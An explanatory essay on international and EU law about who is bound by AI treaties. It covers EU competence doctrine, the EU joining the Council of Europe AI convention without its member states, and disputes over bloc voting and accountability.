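# Supranational blocs as parties alongside their member states in AI agreements

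## How the EU can be bound by an international agreement

The European Union is an organisation of 27 European states that have given part of their law-making power to common institutions. It joins international agreements in its own name, including agreements on artificial intelligence. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation of 46 states, drew up the first binding treaty on AI, and the EU joined it without its member states. The EU signs other AI agreements alongside some of its members, and in a few forums the members sign but the EU does not.

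This matters most for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A promise to test such models or to report accidents is of little use if nobody can tell who made it. Suppose a government outside Europe has received such a promise, and a company in France releases a model without the promised tests. Whether the government should complain to France or to the EU depends on rules much older than these models, which grew largely out of disputes over lorry drivers, toxic chemicals and fishing.

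Accountability, for these agreements, means that an identifiable party owes a duty, must report on it to someone, and faces a consequence for breach. Three questions test for it:

1. Whom does the agreement bind: the EU, its member states, or both?
2. How does the agreement or forum count the bloc's votes, ratifications and reports?
3. Who answers if somebody breaks a commitment on frontier AI?

### Treaties and declarations

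The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986) defines the basic terms for agreements that bodies like the EU join. Under its Article 2, a treaty is a written agreement governed by international law, whatever its title. A state or organisation counts as a party once it has agreed to be bound and the treaty has taken effect for it. The convention itself has no parties in this sense. In July 2025 the United Nations treaty record still listed it as not in force because it lacked the 35 state ratifications or accessions it needs. However, it closely follows the 1969 convention on treaties between states, and lawyers still use its terms.

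A signature can bind a party if the treaty so provides, but parties to a large treaty usually sign first and ratify later (an organisation's equivalent of ratification is an "act of formal confirmation"). In between, Article 18 requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. This duty is narrow, so a country that signed an AI treaty and never ratified it doesn't have to carry out the treaty's obligations or report on them.

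A political declaration has even less legal effect. The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, is now trying to clarify the line between binding and non-binding agreements. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Rolf Einar Fife, 2026) presents its drafting committee's first five draft conclusions. The committee describes a non-binding agreement as a written agreement that "as such" creates no rights or obligations under international law. It deliberately calls those who adopt one "participants", because "parties" is a term used for treaties.

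Whether a text is binding depends on the common intention of the participants, judged case by case. The committee considers a clause declaring the text non-binding "normally sufficient", but other provisions, such as a clause on settling disputes, can contradict it. Some members wanted such a clause to create a presumption that the text is non-binding. Others objected that this would let participants write obligations and then disown them. Without such a clause, all the elements must be weighed together. The title carries little weight, and in a case between Somalia and Kenya the International Court of Justice did not treat the label "memorandum of understanding" as decisive. The list of indicators is still to come.

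Participants in a declaration on frontier AI owe no legal duty under it, whether the participant is the EU, Germany or both, so the answer to the third question is already a poor one. Non-binding texts can still matter later, for example as evidence of how states read a treaty.

### Competence and the lorry drivers' case

Whether the EU or its members conclude a binding treaty depends on competence, the legal power to act on a subject. Articles 2 to 6 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), one of the EU's two main treaties, set out who holds that power for each subject. Where the EU has exclusive competence, members may legislate only with its permission or to implement its acts. The exclusive subjects are customs, competition rules for the internal market, monetary policy for the euro countries, conservation of marine life, and trade policy. Far more subjects fall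 under shared competence, where both may legislate, but members only to the extent that the EU has not. Members regain the power if the EU gives up its rules. In research, EU activity never prevents members from running their own.

AI is on none of these lists. The EU's main AI law, the AI Act of 2024, rests primarily on Article 114 TFEU, the power to harmonise rules for the internal market, which is a shared field. A doctrine from 1971 complicates the inference that the EU and all 27 members would therefore have a claim to join an AI treaty.

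In 1962 five of the six states then in the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, signed an agreement on the working conditions of crews in international road transport (ERTA, or AETR in French). Too few countries ratified it, and negotiators began revising it in 1967. In March 1969, during those negotiations, the Community passed its own regulation on driving and rest periods. A year later the Council, made up of the member states' ministers, decided that the six states would finish the negotiations and become the contracting parties. The Commission, the Community's executive, asked the European Court of Justice to annul that decision.

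The Court ruled against the Council in the *AETR* judgment, Case 22/70 (1971). It held that each time the Community lays down common rules, the member states lose the right, "acting individually or even collectively", to take on obligations towards outside countries that affect those rules. Otherwise the members could use outside agreements to undermine rules they had made together. The Council had argued, with some reason, that the Community held only the powers its founding treaty conferred, and that the article on transport contained nothing about agreements with outside countries. It added that if some external power did exist, the members would at least share it.

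The Commission still lost the case, even though the judgment established the EU's exclusive power. Much of the negotiation had taken place before the 1969 regulation existed, and telling the other countries so late that a different body now held the power might have wrecked the talks. The Court therefore let the six member states go ahead, on the basis that they acted "in the interest and on behalf of the Community". The member states joined the agreement, but the Community did not.

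### The test in Article 3(2)

The doctrine now sits in the founding treaty. Under Article 3(2) TFEU, the EU alone may conclude an agreement if an EU legislative act provides for it, if the EU needs the agreement in order to exercise an internal power, or in so far as concluding it "may affect common rules or alter their scope". The Court itself regards the last of these as a codification of its earlier case law, as the Kluwer Copyright Blog noted in *It takes one to tango* (2014), a comment on copyright-related treaties. (Article 216(1) has very similar wording, but it settles a prior matter, namely whether the EU may conclude the agreement at all.)

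To apply the test, one compares whom and what the planned agreement covers with the EU law already in force. According to case law cited in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) on signing the AI convention, an agreement may affect common rules where EU law covers the area "to a large extent". The Jacques Delors Institute (2025), a think tank, stresses that settled case law requires a specific analysis of each planned agreement, so the subject alone does not decide the question.

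The EU can have the sole right to join an agreement even when the agreement does not conflict with EU law. The Commission found the AI convention fully compatible with the AI Act, but still concluded that only the EU should join, because the two instruments covered the same actors and the same matter. The reason for this doctrine is that if all 27 member states owed outside countries duties on a subject that EU law governs, any later change to that law could put them in breach, so each would have a reason to resist the change.

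The same reasoning limits the doctrine. According to the Commission, the AI Act excludes national security, defence and research. A treaty on military AI would therefore overlap with few common rules, and the case for exclusive EU power would be weak. Exclusive power would probably be disputed for a treaty on what laboratories may do with a frontier model before release. Every new EU law on AI also expands the area in which member states can no longer make agreements on their own.

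### EU-only, mixed, or member states only

The EU is a party to an EU-only agreement, but its member states are not. Under Article 218 TFEU, the Council authorises the negotiations and the signature and then concludes the agreement, normally by qualified majority, which is a weighted vote. A government can therefore vote against an agreement and still have duties under it. The European Parliament must consent if the agreement covers a field where the EU's ordinary legislative procedure applies. A government can also ask the Court of Justice in advance whether the agreement is compatible with the EU's treaties. An adverse opinion blocks the agreement unless it or the treaties are amended.

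A mixed agreement has both the EU and member states as parties. This is the usual form when the EU has authority over part of the subject and the member states have authority over another part. For example, all the member states were parties, alongside the EU, to the Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on long-lasting toxic chemicals. Mixed agreements include more parties, but they also create the problem of determining which party owes which obligations.

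Sometimes only the member states join, because the subject still belongs to them, because the treaty admits only states, or because, as in the lorry drivers' case, they began negotiating before the EU gained the power to act. Members that join alone in a field of EU competence must still act in the common interest, but outside countries will see only states listed as parties.

### Whom an outside country can hold to the treaty

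When the EU concludes an agreement, Article 216(2) TFEU makes it binding on the EU's institutions and on the member states. Such agreements prevail over the EU's own legislation, according to case law quoted in Policy Department A's *First appraisal of the EU-UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement* (2021), a European Parliament paper. A member state that ignored the agreement would breach EU law, and the Commission could take it to court.

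An EU-only treaty does not make the member states parties. Under the 1986 Vienna Convention, France would be a "third State" to such a treaty, and a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent. The Convention's preamble leaves relations between an organisation and its members to the organisation's own rules, so Article 216(2) applies between the EU and France. Canada or Japan could not invoke it against France, but would have a claim against the EU. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea reached the same result for fishing, holding that only the organisation, not its members, may be liable for breach of a fisheries access agreement that the organisation concluded (opinion summarised in a press release, ITLOS 2015).

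Under Article 27 of the 1986 convention, an organisation may not invoke its own rules to justify failing to perform a treaty. So if a national authority in one member state neglects its job, the EU has to answer to the outside party and then deal with that state internally.

This mostly helps accountability, because the outside party has a single addressee, the EU, whose courts can compel the member states to comply. The weakness is that the Commission decides whether and how quickly to pursue a member state, and the outside party has no control over that decision.

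### Who speaks in a mixed agreement

When the EU and its member states are both parties to an agreement, the other parties need to know which of them owes a given duty. The standard device is a declaration of competence, which sets out which subjects fall to the EU and which to its members. The Stockholm Convention requires one, and *Commission v Sweden* (2010) quotes the declaration deposited by the European Community, the EU's predecessor. The Community accepted responsibility for the obligations "covered by Community law in force", promised a list of the relevant laws, and added that its competence was by nature "subject to continuous development". The Court of Justice remarked that the declaration contained no specific rules on dividing competence. To determine who was responsible for a breach, an outside government would have had to work out what EU chemicals law covered at the time.

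The dispute was about the duty of sincere cooperation, which requires EU members to help the EU carry out its tasks and to refrain from measures that could jeopardise its aims. In July 2005 Sweden, on its own, proposed adding the industrial chemical PFOS to the Stockholm Convention's list of substances for elimination. The Commission sued. It did not claim that the EU had exclusive competence, and the Court proceeded on the basis that competence was shared.

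Sweden replied that it had informed and consulted everyone, had tried to agree on a joint proposal, and had waited long enough. Denmark, the Netherlands, Finland and the United Kingdom supported it. The United Kingdom argued that if the duty of sincere cooperation could stop a state from acting on its own in a shared field, the EU would gain exclusive power in practice that the law did not give it.

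The Court ruled against Sweden, holding that the duty of cooperation applies whether competence is exclusive or shared, and that it can require a member state to refrain from acting even before the Council has taken a formal decision. The Court found evidence of a common strategy to deal with other chemicals first, partly because of cost, in Council conclusions from March 2005 and the minutes of a working party.

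The court also considered the convention's voting rules. The EU has as many votes as it has member states that are parties, but it may not vote if any of them does, and they may not vote if it does. If Sweden had voted for its own proposal, the EU could not have voted, and if the EU had voted against it, Sweden could not have defended it. If the other parties had adopted the proposal, the new rule could have bound the EU unless it opted out within a year, and it was disputed whether the EU could opt out.

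The British objection still has some force, given how little it took to establish a "common strategy". A member state in a mixed AI treaty that wanted a stricter testing rule than its neighbours could find itself in Sweden's position. Other parties would hear a single European view, which might well be more cautious than Sweden's.

### National security and other blocs

National security is the exception, because Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, the EU's other main founding treaty, leaves it the "sole responsibility" of each member state. The AI convention and the AI Act both exclude it. But governments also treat some of the most feared uses of frontier models, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons, as national security matters. An EU commitment does not cover an intelligence service's use of a frontier model, which is its own government's responsibility, while a commercial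 developer selling the same model comes under EU law. An agreement meant to cover both would probably need the member states as parties in their own right.

Other regional blocs can't bind their members as the EU does. Under Article 6 of the 1986 convention, an organisation's power to make treaties depends on its own rules. The African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) can make agreements as organisations, but their members have not given them a general power to pass laws that apply inside the member states. Neither has a counterpart to Article 216(2) that makes its treaties binding on its members, and neither has a common AI law for an ERTA-style doctrine to protect. A country that wants a binding AI commitment from Kenya or Indonesia therefore has to get it from that state itself.

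## Why the EU joined the Council of Europe AI convention without its member states

EU member states could have joined the Council of Europe's AI convention alongside the EU. Article 30, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), opens the convention to all Council of Europe states, including the 27 EU members, as well as to the EU and the outside countries that helped write it. Article 27 has a disconnection clause, under which "Parties which are members of the European Union" would apply EU rules among themselves, as long as they respected the convention's object and purpose. No EU state can use this clause today, because none is a party. The 27 stayed out because of a dispute over EU law between the Commission and the governments that took place mostly in the summer of 2024.

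### The Commission's case

The Council of the EU authorised the European Commission to negotiate for the EU in November 2022, although all 46 Council of Europe states also took part in the talks. The Council of Europe adopted the text on 17 May 2024 and planned to open it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. On 26 June, thirteen days after the EU adopted the AI Act, the Commission proposed that the EU sign the convention without its member states.

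The Commission compared the convention with the AI Act. Both cover public bodies and private companies, although the convention lets each party choose whether to apply its principles to private companies directly or to take "other appropriate measures". Both exclude national security, defence and most research. They take their definition of an AI system from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and provide for risk assessment, record-keeping, transparency, ways to complain and independent supervision. The Commission concluded that the convention's scope "coincides" with that of the AI Act, which meant that, under the Article 3(2) test, only the EU had the power to enter into the treaty.

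The word "coincides" overstated the overlap, because the convention also has provisions on protecting democratic processes, putting important questions about AI to public consultation, and encouraging digital skills "for all segments of the population". The last of these is largely education policy, where the EU may support its member states but may not harmonise their laws.

### Deadlock and a written vote

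The member states' governments resisted. Bertuzzi (2024) reported for the news service MLex on 8 July, in *EU's signature of world's first AI treaty faces delay amid deadlock*, that the two sides were clashing over who had the competence to sign and that most member states did not expect the EU to be ready by September. On 24 July, the member states' ambassadors agreed to put a revised compromise text to a written vote, according to the Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2024).

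That vote closed on the evening of 28 August, eight days before the ceremony. The Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2024) gives the result as 24 governments in favour and three abstentions, without naming the three. In a qualified-majority vote, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against because it does not count towards the majority. Portugal and France attached critical statements, but that doesn't prove they abstained, since Italy attached one to a later vote in which every government voted in favour.

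The compromise in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision* (2024) on signing kept the Commission's conclusion that only the EU becomes a party, but changed much of the surrounding text. The Commission's draft had described the AI Act as "fully harmonised rules", which the governments changed to rules "generally based on full harmonisation". They also changed "coincides" to say that the convention and the AI Act coincide "to a large extent", and cited other EU laws on discrimination, data protection, online platforms, political advertising and product safety to cover the rest. Finally, they added passages on national security, votes and future agreements, which the draft had not mentioned.

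The Commission accepted the text but recorded two objections. It did not want the passage on votes to limit its right to decide which proposals to make. It also objected to an article instructing it to sign the convention, because the Court of Justice had held in April 2024 that signing international agreements outside foreign and security policy was the Commission's prerogative.

### Portugal, Italy and the Court's case law

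Portugal argued in its statement that the convention concerned shared competences that did not meet the test in Article 3(2) TFEU, particularly on matters the AI Act excludes. Italy argued similarly a year later, in a statement printed with the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). It saw the AI Act itself as supporting a "concurrent competence", because the Act reserves national security to the member states and needs national legislation to take full effect.

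In response, the Commission cites four rulings from 2014 to 2017, in each of which the Court found exclusive EU power. The closest precedent is Case C-114/12, which also concerned a Council of Europe convention, on the rights of broadcasters. The governments had decided to negotiate it alongside the EU. The Court annulled their decision and held that an agreement can affect common rules even if the two do not fully overlap. This answers much of the objection. Portugal would need to show that large parts of the AI convention fall outside EU law, and the provisions on digital skills or public consultation probably aren't enough.

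The Court's 2017 opinion on the Marrakesh Treaty, which makes it easier to produce books for blind people, weakens Italy's point about national legislation. EU copyright law let each member state choose whether to have an exception for people with disabilities, and several governments argued that this choice kept the competence shared. The Court disagreed because member states could make that choice only within limits set by EU law. National laws that name a supervisor or set penalties under the AI Act look similar. Member states may implement EU acts even where the EU's competence is exclusive, so the need for such laws is weak evidence that the competence is shared.

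The other two rulings support the same conclusion. In one, the Court held that member states could no longer decide individually whether to accept new countries into the Hague Convention on child abduction. In the other, Green Network, it held that Italy could not make its own agreement with Switzerland on recognising certificates for green electricity.

The Commission's position still has weaknesses. The Court requires a specific analysis of each agreement, but the June 2024 proposal gave the overlap only a few paragraphs, which asserted it more than they demonstrated it. The Commission has also lost a similar case. In a 2018 judgment on Antarctic marine reserves, which the Commission cites on the separate question of the power to negotiate, the Court rejected its claim that the EU could act without the member states. The member states might also have asked for the exception that the Court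 made in the lorry drivers' case, since negotiators finished the AI convention four weeks before the EU adopted the AI Act. But the other countries had dealt with the Commission from early on, so the member states would have struggled to argue that a late change of negotiator would upset them.

The Commission therefore probably had the stronger argument on most of the convention. When it proposed ratification in June 2025, it had dropped "coincides" and wrote that the two texts "overlap".

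### Twenty-seven votes or 27 more parties

In return for staying out of the convention, the member states' governments secured a commitment in recital 6 of the signing decision that the EU will try to obtain 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), which approved ratification, repeats this commitment almost word for word. The Conference will make recommendations on interpreting the convention and consider amendments. The parties must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within 12 months of the convention's entry into force, so a single objection could prevent the EU from getting the 27 votes.

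If the EU gets the votes, the Commission will cast them after "enhanced coordination" with member state governments. The Council of the EU takes part in forming every position, and each member state may send one representative in the EU delegation. If the EU does not get the votes, the Commission should propose that the member states be "empowered" to join the convention alongside the EU.

The word "empowered" comes from Article 2(1) TFEU, the rule on exclusive competence. Under this fallback, the 27 member states would become parties with the EU's permission and, in the recital's words, "with full respect for the exclusive competence of the Union". Each side could keep its legal theory, because the governments would get seats without the Commission having to concede that any of the competence was theirs.

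It is doubtful how firmly the recital binds the Commission, because a recital explains a decision and doesn't create duties in the way its articles do. In its 2024 statement, the Commission promised only to "consider other appropriate courses of action" if it failed to get 27 votes. France insisted that the Commission first seek the votes and, if it failed, propose accession by the member states. If neither the votes nor accession came about, France would regard the EU's general interest as badly defended and examine "all appropriate steps forward", a phrase it did not explain. Italy repeated the demand in July 2025. By then the Commission had moved towards their position, writing in its ratification proposal that it "will propose" accession by the member states if the votes are refused.

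France and Italy based their arguments on the EU's influence. Neither mentioned how the fallback, in which member states would join the convention themselves, would affect non-EU parties. Those parties would have 27 more governments that owed them duties directly, so a country that wanted Germany or France to be accountable to it would have some reason to refuse the EU its 27 votes.

Recital 8 limits the arrangement to this convention. For any amendment to it or any later agreement, "including in the area of AI", the EU and its members will divide power afresh according to the features of the text. Governments already use this flexibility. Hungary (2025), a statement to the Council, opposed a common EU position on a Council of Europe recommendation about equality and AI. Its first objection was that the procedure in Article 218(9) TFEU, which sets EU positions on acts with legal effects,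 was unnecessary. The Committee of Ministers issues such recommendations, and member states represent themselves there, so a common EU position determines how 27 governments use their own seats.

### Ratification and the EU's two declarations

The EU signed the convention in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, together with Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Montenegro, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom and the United States. No EU member state signed. In July 2025 all 27 governments voted to ask for the European Parliament's consent. Parliament consented on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The governments approved ratification without debate at a meeting of foreign ministers on 21 April 2026 (Council of the EU, *List of 'A' Items*, 2026). The EU ratified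 the convention in Chișinău, Moldova, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026).

The EU's ratification comes with two declarations. The first concerns private companies, where the convention gives parties a choice. The EU chose the stricter option and undertook to apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available there or use them there. This helps with frontier AI, because the EU owes other parties a treaty duty that covers developers selling models in Europe. However, the EU will meet that duty through the AI Act, and the convention lets a party amend its declaration at any time. The convention also mostly leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for use, so it barely covers models still inside a laboratory.

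Under the second declaration, the convention applies wherever the EU's founding treaties apply, but only "with regard to the competence of the Union". Article 34 of the convention allows only one reservation, which is for federal states, and the EU is not a state. If the EU used the declaration to argue that it owes nothing on matters its members control, another party could reply that the declaration was in effect a reservation. The EU could answer that an organisation can only promise what its own rules allow, and that the other countries knew those rules when they negotiated. The argument would matter most for national security.

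### The national security gap

Article 3(4) of the convention excludes defence altogether. Under Article 3(2) of the convention (not to be confused with Article 3(2) TFEU), a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security, "with the understanding that" those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the party's democratic institutions and processes.

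In 2024, Portugal drew attention to the understanding attached to the convention's national security exclusion. It recalled that the exclusion is not total because of this understanding, and that the remaining obligation concerns a subject the member states never handed to the EU. The strength of this argument depends on whether the understanding is a condition or only restates duties that states already have under other treaties. If it is a condition, some party has to guarantee that security services keep to it. The EU can't, because national security is the sole responsibility of each member state, so the members would have needed to join as well. If it only restates existing duties, the member states had nothing new to accept, and the EU could join alone.

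The second reading is more natural for such a soft word. But in its June 2024 proposal, the Commission wrote that such activities "must be, in any case," consistent with human rights law, which sounds like a condition. The Council avoided the question in Recital 4 of Decision 2026/1080, which treats national security as simply excluded and omits the understanding. The Council also asked the Commission not to discuss the subject or take any position on it in the Conference of the Parties.

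The practical result is the same on both readings. If the United Kingdom ratifies, other parties can ask it in the Conference how its intelligence agencies use AI, and the British government at least has the authority to reply. Nobody there can reply for the French or German agencies. The convention does not require parties to apply it to their security services, but a state that joins may choose to. EU members do not have that option while they stay outside.

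The member states remain bound by human rights law. All 27 belong to the European Convention on Human Rights, and people can take them to its court in Strasbourg. They lack the part specific to AI, such as documented risk assessment and a body of other governments that can ask about it. If the EU failed to obtain its 27 votes and the member states joined, that would close much of this gap, although neither France nor Italy gave this as a reason for wanting them to join.

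### A police system in one member state

To see how a complaint would be handled, suppose the convention is in force for both the EU and the United Kingdom. Spanish police start using an AI system to identify suspects in crowds, and it wrongly flags some British residents. The British government believes Spain has neglected the convention's rules on privacy, equality and procedural safeguards.

A Council of Europe country that has joined the AI convention has no claim against Spain under it, because Spain is not a party. It could raise a concern with Spain as a diplomatic courtesy. It could also bring a case between states under the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds both countries, but Canada or Japan could not.

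The British government's claim under the AI convention is against the EU, which has promised to apply the convention to public authorities and cannot excuse itself by blaming Spain. Under Article 29, the two sides must then negotiate or use any other peaceful means they choose, including the Conference of the Parties, which can help them reach a "friendly settlement". No court has automatic jurisdiction. If the EU denies the breach and declines arbitration, the British government can keep raising the case in the Conference but has few other options.

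The EU's reply would depend on its own law. If the AI Act permits the system, the dispute is about whether the AI Act satisfies the convention, and the EU answers for its own rules. If the system breaks EU law, the Commission can send Spain a formal notice, then a reasoned opinion, and then take Spain to the Court of Justice. If Spain ignores a judgment against it, the Commission can ask the court for financial penalties. This process can take years, and the British government has no say in it. The Commission cannot order the Spanish police to switch the system off, because police use is supervised mainly by national authorities.

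Two complications could stop the Commission earlier. First, the Council has decided that the EU will implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law. If Spain had broken the convention without breaking a more detailed EU rule, the Commission would have to propose new legislation or rely on the convention's general wording, which mostly requires parties to "adopt or maintain measures". The problem would be greater in Denmark or Ireland, which have special arrangements in EU justice policy and are not fully bound by the AI Act's rules on biometric systems in policing. Second, enforcing the convention conflicts with the Commission's role of defending the EU's record before the other parties, because a public case against Spain would give the British government evidence that the EU was in breach.

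Spain might also say that the system protects national security, but that claim could still be challenged under EU law. The AI Act exempts only systems used "exclusively" for national security, and the Court of Justice held in 2020, in a case about British intelligence agencies and bulk telephone data, that a government does not escape EU law merely by invoking national security. The Commission could challenge Spain's claim in court, and the people whom the system flagged could do so through the Spanish courts, but the British government could not. If the claim held up, Britain would have no party to complain to under the AI convention.

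## Votes, ratifications and reports under the AI convention

The convention is not yet in force, although the British complaint about Spanish police assumed it was. Under Article 30 (Council of Europe, 2024), five signatories must ratify it first, including at least three Council of Europe member states. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed.

### One ratification out of five

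On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database record, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. The signatories are the EU, 15 Council of Europe states that are not EU members, and Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Albania was the most recent to sign, in June (Council of Europe, 2026). Even if four more signatories had ratified on 24 October, the convention could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027.

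The convention has not yet taken effect, so no one is a party to it, including the EU. The EU consented to be bound when it ratified, but for now its only duty is not to defeat the convention's purpose. No one can request a report from it under the convention, and there is no Conference of the Parties in which to raise a complaint.

The AI convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU can count toward the five but not the three, because it isn't a member state. By joining alone, the EU ruled out 27 of the 46 states that could have supplied the three. Those three must now come from the 19 members outside the EU, four of which (Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye) haven't signed. Otherwise, any three EU countries could have met the condition, and the EU's own ratification would also have counted toward the five,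 since the convention lacks the Paris climate agreement's rule against counting a bloc in addition to its members.

It is hard to tell how much delay this has caused, because none of the 15 has ratified either, and some want to change their own laws first. Switzerland decided in February 2025 to ratify, and its government is drafting a bill on transparency, data protection, discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. The public consultation on that bill is scheduled for spring 2027, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the Swiss communications office, OFCOM. Parliament would take up the bill only afterwards, so Swiss ratification before 2028 looks unlikely.

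Some published counts are wrong. Digi.no's *Norge har signert juridisk bindende KI-traktat*, a Norwegian news report on the opening for signature, included "the EU countries" among those that had already signed. In an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, Werner (2024) reported that the convention had enough ratifications and would take effect that November, and listed the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified. France has not signed, contrary to both articles, and the United Kingdom and Norway have signed but not ratified.

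### Twenty-seven votes or one

The convention does not set how many votes each party gets, so the Conference of the Parties will have to settle the EU's bid for 27 votes when it adopts its rules of procedure.

If all 21 signatories joined, the EU would hold 57% of the votes (27 of 47) with the 27 votes it wants, or 5% (1 of 21) with a single vote. But the Conference has to write its rules in the first year, when it may have only a handful of members, which would make the gap much wider.

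| Parties other than the EU and its members | EU has 27 votes | EU has one vote | All 27 members join and the EU keeps one vote of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the minimum for entry into force) | 27 of 31 (87%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 28 of 32 (88%) |
| 20 (all other current signatories) | 27 of 47 (57%) | 1 of 21 (5%) | 28 of 48 (58%) |
| 30 (every other state that may sign now) | 27 of 57 (47%) | 1 of 31 (3%) | 28 of 58 (48%) |

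The 30 states in the bottom row are the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU and the 11 non-members that helped negotiate the text. With 27 votes, the EU could win any simple-majority vote alone until 27 other parties had joined, and any two-thirds vote until 14 had.

The last column shows the fallback that France and Italy pressed for, in which the member states join too. It gives the EU side almost exactly the same share of the votes as 27 votes for the EU would. The other parties couldn't prevent this, because Article 30 already allows every Council of Europe member to sign. So a government that refuses to give the EU 27 votes, to keep it from dominating the Conference, may be outvoted anyway.

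The votes decide fairly little. According to the explanatory report the Council of Europe (2024) published with the convention, the Conference's recommendations on interpretation are not legally binding, though parties should take them into account in good faith.

Those recommendations could still matter for frontier AI. Article 16 calls for testing AI systems before first use "where appropriate", and the Conference could recommend that the most capable general-purpose models always be tested. The EU will carry out the convention only through its own laws, so it has a lasting reason to resist any interpretation that goes further than those laws. It could block such an interpretation if it held a majority of the votes, but with a single vote it might have to explain to Canada or Japan why its law falls short.

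The explanatory report defines consensus as the absence of any sustained objection, so a single party could block the rules of procedure, whether it is San Marino with one vote or the EU with 27. The convention has no penalty for missing the twelve-month deadline to adopt them. A stalemate would affect reporting as well as voting, because the Conference sets the format of reports under the same rules. Parties would still have to report, but each could choose its own format.

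The Council has asked the Commission to take no position on national security in the Conference. If the Commission complied and the Conference decided by consensus, the EU could not block a recommendation about intelligence services, however many votes it had, because a delegation that takes no position does not object.

### What other treaties do about bloc votes

The nearest precedent is the Istanbul Convention, the Council of Europe's convention on violence against women, which the EU joined in 2023. Its Committee of the Parties gives each party one vote and decides by two thirds of the votes cast, although in practice it has always reached consensus. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025) describes the dispute that followed. The committee's secretariat suggested new rules in August 2023, and the EU and the United Kingdom each presented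 their own ideas in May 2024. Several non-EU states opposed the EU's version, and the committee could not agree. Its chair then sought a compromise.

The committee's secretariat circulated the result in February 2025, for adoption unless somebody objected by 30 April. It left the voting rule unchanged. The EU gets one vote in addition to those of its member states that are parties, of which there were 22. The committee must make every effort to reach consensus before it votes, and it must review the rules within three years. Several non-EU states accepted this only as a temporary arrangement, because they want one solution for every Council of Europe convention that the EU joins.

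Under that compromise the EU and its members hold 23 of 39 votes, or 59%, short of the two thirds needed. The same rule in the AI convention would give the EU only one vote, since none of its members has joined. The review is due by about the end of April 2028. The AI convention's deadline for rules of procedure can't fall before February 2028, so the two negotiations may well overlap, which would give states that want one answer for both treaties a chance to ask for it.

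The most careful rules are in the 2018 protocol that modernises Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty. An appendix lets a regional organisation cast as many votes as it has member states that are parties, provided that none of them votes separately. Substantive decisions need four fifths of the votes. When the committee reviews whether a party is complying, the four fifths must include a majority of the states outside any such organisation, and the party under review can't vote. If the review concerns a matter within the organisation's competence, neither the organisation nor any of its members can vote.

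These safeguards would matter most in the AI convention's early years. With 27 votes and only four other parties, the EU would have more than four fifths of the total, but it would need the support of three of the other four to pass a finding on compliance. If all the signatories joined, it would need 11 of the other 20 under either test. It would have no vote on a complaint about its own supervision of AI companies.

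Under Convention 108, however, a bloc gets votes only for member states that are parties. The same rule applies under the Stockholm Convention and under World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) treaties, including the Marrakesh Treaty on books for blind people, which the EU joined without its members. Read literally, the rule gives the EU no votes for its members if it joins a treaty alone. The EU is therefore seeking a fairly large departure from the usual clause in the AI convention. Governments argued over bloc votes again in November 2024, at the WIPO conference in Riyadh on a treaty about registering designs.

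The EU has tried to solve this problem before by having member states join a treaty to supply the votes. In 2019 it joined the Geneva Act of the Lisbon Agreement, a WIPO treaty that protects names of regional products such as cheeses and wines. The Council authorised any member state to join alongside the EU if it wished, largely because the EU's votes depended on how many members were parties. The Commission, which had not proposed this, sued. In 2022 the Court of Justice annulled the authorisation (Case C-24/20), holding that the Council had changed the proposal so much that it infringed the Commission's right of initiative. That is probably why the AI decision has the Commission "propose" accession by the member states, although the Council might have preferred to authorise it directly.

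### The argument for 27 votes and the argument against

The Council of the EU wants the EU to have a number of votes "reflecting its weight in the Council of Europe", where all 27 member states have seats. Had those states joined the AI convention individually, they would have had 27 votes, and nobody could have complained. Exclusive competence is a matter of internal EU law, and it seems harsh to give countries with some 450 million people the same vote as Andorra because they organised themselves to speak together. A party with 5% of the votes also has less reason to take a Conference seriously when other parties can outvote it on the meaning of its own main AI law.

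Opponents can cite the explanatory report, which describes the Conference as a way of ensuring "equal participation of all Parties" in decisions. The report isn't an authoritative interpretation, and equal participation needn't mean equal votes, but the phrase still helps their case. Their better argument is that 27 states joining a treaty bring 27 sets of duties and 27 governments that can disagree in public, while the EU would bring only one set of duties and one public position with its votes. The EU's own decision requires "uniform positions", so a member state that wanted stricter rules would be constrained as Sweden was in the chemicals case.

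On balance, the case against giving the EU 27 unconditional votes is stronger than the case for it. The EU would have a good claim to those votes if it accepted a rule against voting on its own compliance, as in Convention 108, and agreed to report country by country. Neither concession would affect its exclusive competence.

### Where the EU still counts as one

The Secretary General of the Council of Europe must convene the Conference if a majority of the parties requests it (Article 23). With 21 parties, that would take 11 requests, and the EU's would count as one even if it had 27 votes in the Conference.

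Under Article 28, an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so the EU and Iceland each have one veto. If all the current signatories became parties, an amendment would need 21 acceptances, or 48 if the EU's member states joined as well, so EU-only membership makes the convention easier to amend. This difference matters less because the drafters meant the procedure for small procedural and technical changes and expected larger ones to come in separate protocols. A protocol on frontier models would raise the question again of whether the EU joins alone.

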